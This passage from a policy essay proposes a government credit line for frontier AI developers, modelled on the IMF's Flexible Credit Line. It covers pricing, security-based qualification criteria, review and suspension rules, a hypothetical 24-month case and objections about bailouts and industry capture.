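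Developers could also inspect one another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how US nuclear operators do this. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.) The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and gives each operator a report card. The industry's mutual insurer, which belongs to the companies it insures, covers only the institute's members and uses the inspections to set its prices. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. Competitors know where to look for problems, and they also suffer if one company's accident turns the public against the industry. But policyholders vote on the board of a mutual, so a mutual would be better suited to providing inspections than to making final decisions.

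Either system would take time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that one proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and will take years to create. This is another reason to start with the simplest criteria.

### What would the state publish?

The state could publish the assessors' reports, as the IMF does for an FCL, leaving out details that would help a thief and saying what kind of detail it had removed. It should also publish the criteria, so that developers can prepare for the assessment. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, the US administration regularly holds back frontier models using criteria it has not specified.

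The state could keep applications from alarming investors by assessing every developer above a certain size each year, whether or not it applies, and making offers privately. It could then announce all the accepted lines on the same day. The IMF's guidance includes a procedure for approving several countries' lines together. But there are so few developers that no secrecy rule could stop investors from drawing conclusions about any developer missing from the announcement.

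### How large a line, and at what price?

The IMF's method for sizing an FCL also works for a company. Suppose nobody will lend to AI companies for 12 months, and an invented developer faces the following:

- Its revenue falls to $30 billion.
- It has to pay $42 billion for computing power, staff and other costs.
- Debts of $12 billion fall due.

The developer is $24 billion short. It must first spend its own $20 billion in cash down to a minimum of $6 billion, which covers $14 billion of the shortfall. A $10 billion line covers the rest. The law should also set a ceiling on any line, like the firm limits that Hagan recommended for the IMF.

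An undrawn line should not count as the developer's own cash. The IMF does not count undrawn FCL money in a country's gross reserves either. If it did, each line would help the country pass the reserves test for the next one.

A $10 billion line would cost $23 million a year at the rate in the earlier IMF example, about 0.23 percent. The IMF can charge so little because countries nearly always repay it, but a failed company may not. Suppose the developer has a 5 percent chance each year of drawing the full line, and the state would then lose 30 percent of the money. The expected loss would be $150 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the line, and any lower fee would be a subsidy. The state could charge more to developers with thinner reserves or weaker security, in line with Trout's earlier proposal for risk-based fees.

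The developer should pay at the start of each year, as countries do, because a developer in crisis may be unable to pay. US nuclear operators have had to share the cost of a very large accident since 1975, but they pay only after it happens. Trout points out that the operators created an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also began paying some premiums upfront. This is modest evidence that early payment encourages self-policing, since the accident is the more obvious explanation.

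### How long would it last, and who checks in between?

The line would run for two years, but access would stop after 12 months unless the developer had passed a review. This rule worked fairly well for Colombia.

Mexico is still slowly leaving the FCL. Mexico Business News' *IMF Cuts Mexico’s Flexible Credit Line to US$24 Billion* (2025) reports that Mexico obtained its eleventh line since 2009, for $24 billion, down from about $35 billion. A state might object less than the IMF does to long use of a credit line, because it could inspect the developer again at each renewal.

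A year is a long time between inspections of an AI company, so the support line could also require a review whenever a developer deploys a much stronger model. This review should start when the company first uses the model widely internally, since spies could steal it from then on. In 2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected the few capable companies to do frontier training runs only once or twice a year. The extra reviews would be manageable at that pace, provided that small updates did not trigger them.

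The other remedy is automatic suspension. The contract would list a few failures that assessors can verify, such as a weakness that would let an outsider copy a model or an incident the developer had concealed. If one occurred, the developer could not draw on the line until assessors confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

### Three levels of support

A state could offer developers three levels of support, modelled on the IMF's instruments.

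| Level | IMF model | Who could have it | Money available | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full line | FCL | A developer that passes every criterion | The whole estimated shortfall, at once | Limits on use; regular reviews |
| Repair line | Precautionary and Liquidity Line | A developer with one or two moderate weaknesses and no serious one | Half at once, the rest after repairs | Named repairs by fixed dates |
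| Emergency loan | Stand-By Arrangement | Any other developer whose sudden failure would do wide damage | Nothing promised; at most half of a full line | Strict terms before and after payment |

For example, a developer on the repair line with good finances but slow incident reporting would have to improve only its reporting. Its fee would follow the same formula as for the full line, so it would pay more if it was more likely to draw on the line or default.

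A developer would have to meet a few demands before it received any money from an emergency loan. A long list would risk the same breakdowns as the IMF's overloaded programmes. The state would take shares, so existing owners would bear the first losses. It would also put assessors inside the company and forbid larger training runs until the developer passed the ordinary criteria. *After the AI Crash* also says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares.

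The AI Now Institute proposes useful rules for enforcement. A company that breaks its conditions would automatically repay part of its support, in proportion to the breach, and compliance would be judged on independent data instead of the company's own claims. A repeat offender would repay with interest and become ineligible for future support. The institute does not want such conditions to justify new subsidies. It notes that many conditions in the US CHIPS Act, which supports chip makers, were not legally binding and that the government dropped them when it implemented the law.

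### Why the emergency loan decides who qualifies

A developer will ask what it would get without qualifying. Suppose again that the chance of a crisis in a given year is 5 percent. In a crisis, shareholders would lose $10 billion if the developer had a full line, $15 billion if it got a lenient emergency loan, and $45 billion if it got a strict one. To qualify, the developer pays the $150 million fee and spends another $300 million a year on security.

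If the emergency loan is lenient, qualifying saves shareholders 5 percent of $5 billion, or $250 million a year. That is less than the $450 million that qualifying costs, so a sensible developer won't apply. If the loan is strict, qualifying saves 5 percent of $35 billion, or $1.75 billion, and the developer will want to qualify. Under the Contingent Credit Line, countries faced a choice like the one in the lenient case.

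Shareholders may suspect that the state will soften its terms when the crisis comes. With these numbers, qualifying still pays unless they think softening is more than about 87 percent likely. If qualifying also meant delaying a profitable model, at a cost of another $1.2 billion a year, it would pay only if they thought softening was less than about 7 percent likely. So the more it costs to qualify, the more confident shareholders must be that the terms will stay strict. A state that doubts it will enforce its terms should begin with criteria that cost developers little to meet.

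A government can also prepare for a developer's failure, so that strict terms are bearable. Hospitals and government offices may depend on the developer's models, but not on its shareholders. *After the AI Crash* proposes turning data centres that lose their commercial use into a public cloud, and continuing research that companies stop funding. With such a plan ready, a government could keep essential services running while the shareholders took the losses.

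### One developer over 24 months

The hypothetical developer with the $10 billion line shows how the review rules would work. It qualifies at the start and pays its fee. In month 5 it deploys a stronger model. In month 9 it fails a security criterion, because a newly hired contractor's accounts would let someone copy the model, and it reports the failure to the assessors. In month 11 the market falls, and lenders stop funding AI companies until month 24.

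From month 12 the developer spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. It also has to repay $6 billion in month 12 and another $6 billion in month 18. Without help, its $20 billion in cash would last until the end of month 19.

| Rule | What happens to the line | Month 11 | Cash at the end of month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review only | Stays open | Draws $10 billion with the weakness unrepaired | $6 billion |
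| Review at each major release | Stays open after a review in month 7 | Draws $10 billion with the weakness unrepaired | $6 billion |
| Automatic suspension, repair by month 13 | Closes in month 9, reopens in month 13 | Cannot draw; uses its own cash | $6 billion |
| Automatic suspension, no repair | Closes in month 9 | Cannot draw; uses its own cash | $1 billion, after a $5 billion emergency loan |

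The figures ignore fees and interest.

Under a yearly review, the assessors know about the weakness for two months but can't act on it. The developer draws all the money just before the review in month 12, which ends the arrangement. The developer survives, but the state has lent $10 billion to a company whose best model a spy could copy. If the market had fallen in month 13 instead, the review would have stopped the payment, so the outcome depends mostly on when the market happens to fall.

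The release review does not help here, because the contractor arrived after the assessors had finished. If the weakness had come with the new model, the assessors would have found it in month 7, and the developer would have had four months to fix it before the market fell.

Automatic suspension gives the best result if the developer makes the repair. The developer then reaches month 23 with as much cash as under the other rules and a safer model. It has the cash to wait because the entry test required it to hold reserves, just as Colombia's reserves helped it through the loss of its line. A developer that never makes the repair runs out of money in month 20 and has to take the emergency loan, and its shareholders lose most of their stake.

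However, the suspension could frighten lenders away before month 11, and suppliers might then demand payment in advance, so the $20 billion would run out sooner. The rule also punishes the developer for reporting its own weakness, so the developer might not report the next one.

A softer rule would deal with both problems. A developer that reported its own failure would move to the repair line, while one that hid a failure would lose all access. In this case the developer could draw $5 billion in month 11 and the other $5 billion in month 13, after the repair. The state could put less pressure on developers but would learn about problems sooner, which seems worthwhile.

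### How a company differs from a country

Prequalification is easier for companies than for countries because a state should find strict terms easier to enforce than the IMF does. The state can make a company's shareholders bear the losses while customers keep the service. A country has no owners for the IMF to replace, and harsh terms fall on citizens who may have had no say in the policies that failed.

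A support line for AI developers would also be harder to provide because frontier developers share suppliers, lenders and often customers, while the IMF lends to countries on several continents. If five developers held $10 billion lines, one market fall could lead to $50 billion of drawings at once. At the 30 percent loss rate used earlier, the state would lose $15 billion, as much as all five would pay in fees over 20 years. The fees would cover the losses on average, but the state would need to be able to absorb a loss of that size in a single year.

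Developers also compete in a way that countries do not. If a line lowered a developer's borrowing costs about as much as new FCLs seem to have lowered countries', the developer might save 0.3 percentage points on $50 billion of debt, or $150 million a year. It would recover its whole fee and could spend the money on building stronger models faster. A state that does not want to subsidise the race would have to charge for this benefit as well as for the risk of default.

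The state is also less independent of the developers than the IMF is of most borrowers. It regulates the developers, buys their products and may soon own some of their shares. The body that decides on support should therefore be separate from any department that does these things.

### Objections

A credit line meant to control expectations of a rescue may also create them. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* observes that companies seeking a bailout usually argue that they are important and worthy of help, for example because they are sound businesses hurt by an outside shock. A developer that passed the credit line's entry test would have official evidence of its worthiness. The institute also argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the US economy, and that its collapse would not spread as a banking collapse does.

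If creditors believed that the state would never help, the objection would be decisive, and the Revolving Door Project's promise of no public money would be the better policy. But they have reasons to think it might. In Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim calls backstops a natural endpoint if governments treat the AI race with China as existential. Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz that he would not approve a rescue until vigorous oversight was in place, which leaves a rescue possible. When creditors already expect open-ended help, a priced line with a ceiling could lower their expectations, but it would raise them if politicians treated the ceiling as a starting point.

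The state may also depend on the developers it has to judge. Semafor reports that when David Sacks ruled out a bailout in 2025, he counted at least five major frontier companies in the US. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* describes OpenAI spreading into chip design, national infrastructure deals and partnerships across the economy. If a company like that failed its assessment, every department using its models would want the assessors to reconsider. Governments can reduce this pressure, but not remove it, by keeping a second supplier and testing that they can switch. The IMF changed its rule for Greece even though it has about 190 members, and a state with five developers would find it harder to refuse one of them.

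A two-year contract with reviews at major releases could probably keep up with changes in a developer's finances and security, because these depend on how the company is run. It could not keep up with changes in how the models behave, since models improve every few months and a new one may need tests that nobody has designed. The line should therefore make no claim about whether a developer's models are safe.

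Compensating outsiders harmed by AI needs separate arrangements from those for a shortage of cash. A country that runs out of dollars mainly hurts its own citizens and creditors, while a harmful AI model can injure people who have never dealt with its developer. A proposal in Lawfare, modeled on the US associations through which insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. Trout would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. A state could make either arrangement a condition of the credit line. It should also let victims collect before it recovers its own loan, or the rescue would come partly at their expense.

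Suspending a line during a crisis could make the crisis worse. Reserves and the repair line reduce this risk for a single developer. They would help less if several developers lost access in the same month, since each announcement would frighten the others' lenders. The state could stop full suspensions once the market index has opened the lines, except when a developer has concealed an incident. Developers would then face a weaker penalty for a new failure during a crisis, but the state would not close lines when developers most needed them.

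Finally, the largest developers may write the rules to suit themselves. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want outside testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They may be right, but they could also afford certification more easily than a small competitor could. A credit line would add to this advantage if investors treated developers without one as unsafe. The state could pay for small developers' assessments and scale the security requirements to the power of their models. Developers could comment publicly on the criteria but should have no vote on them.
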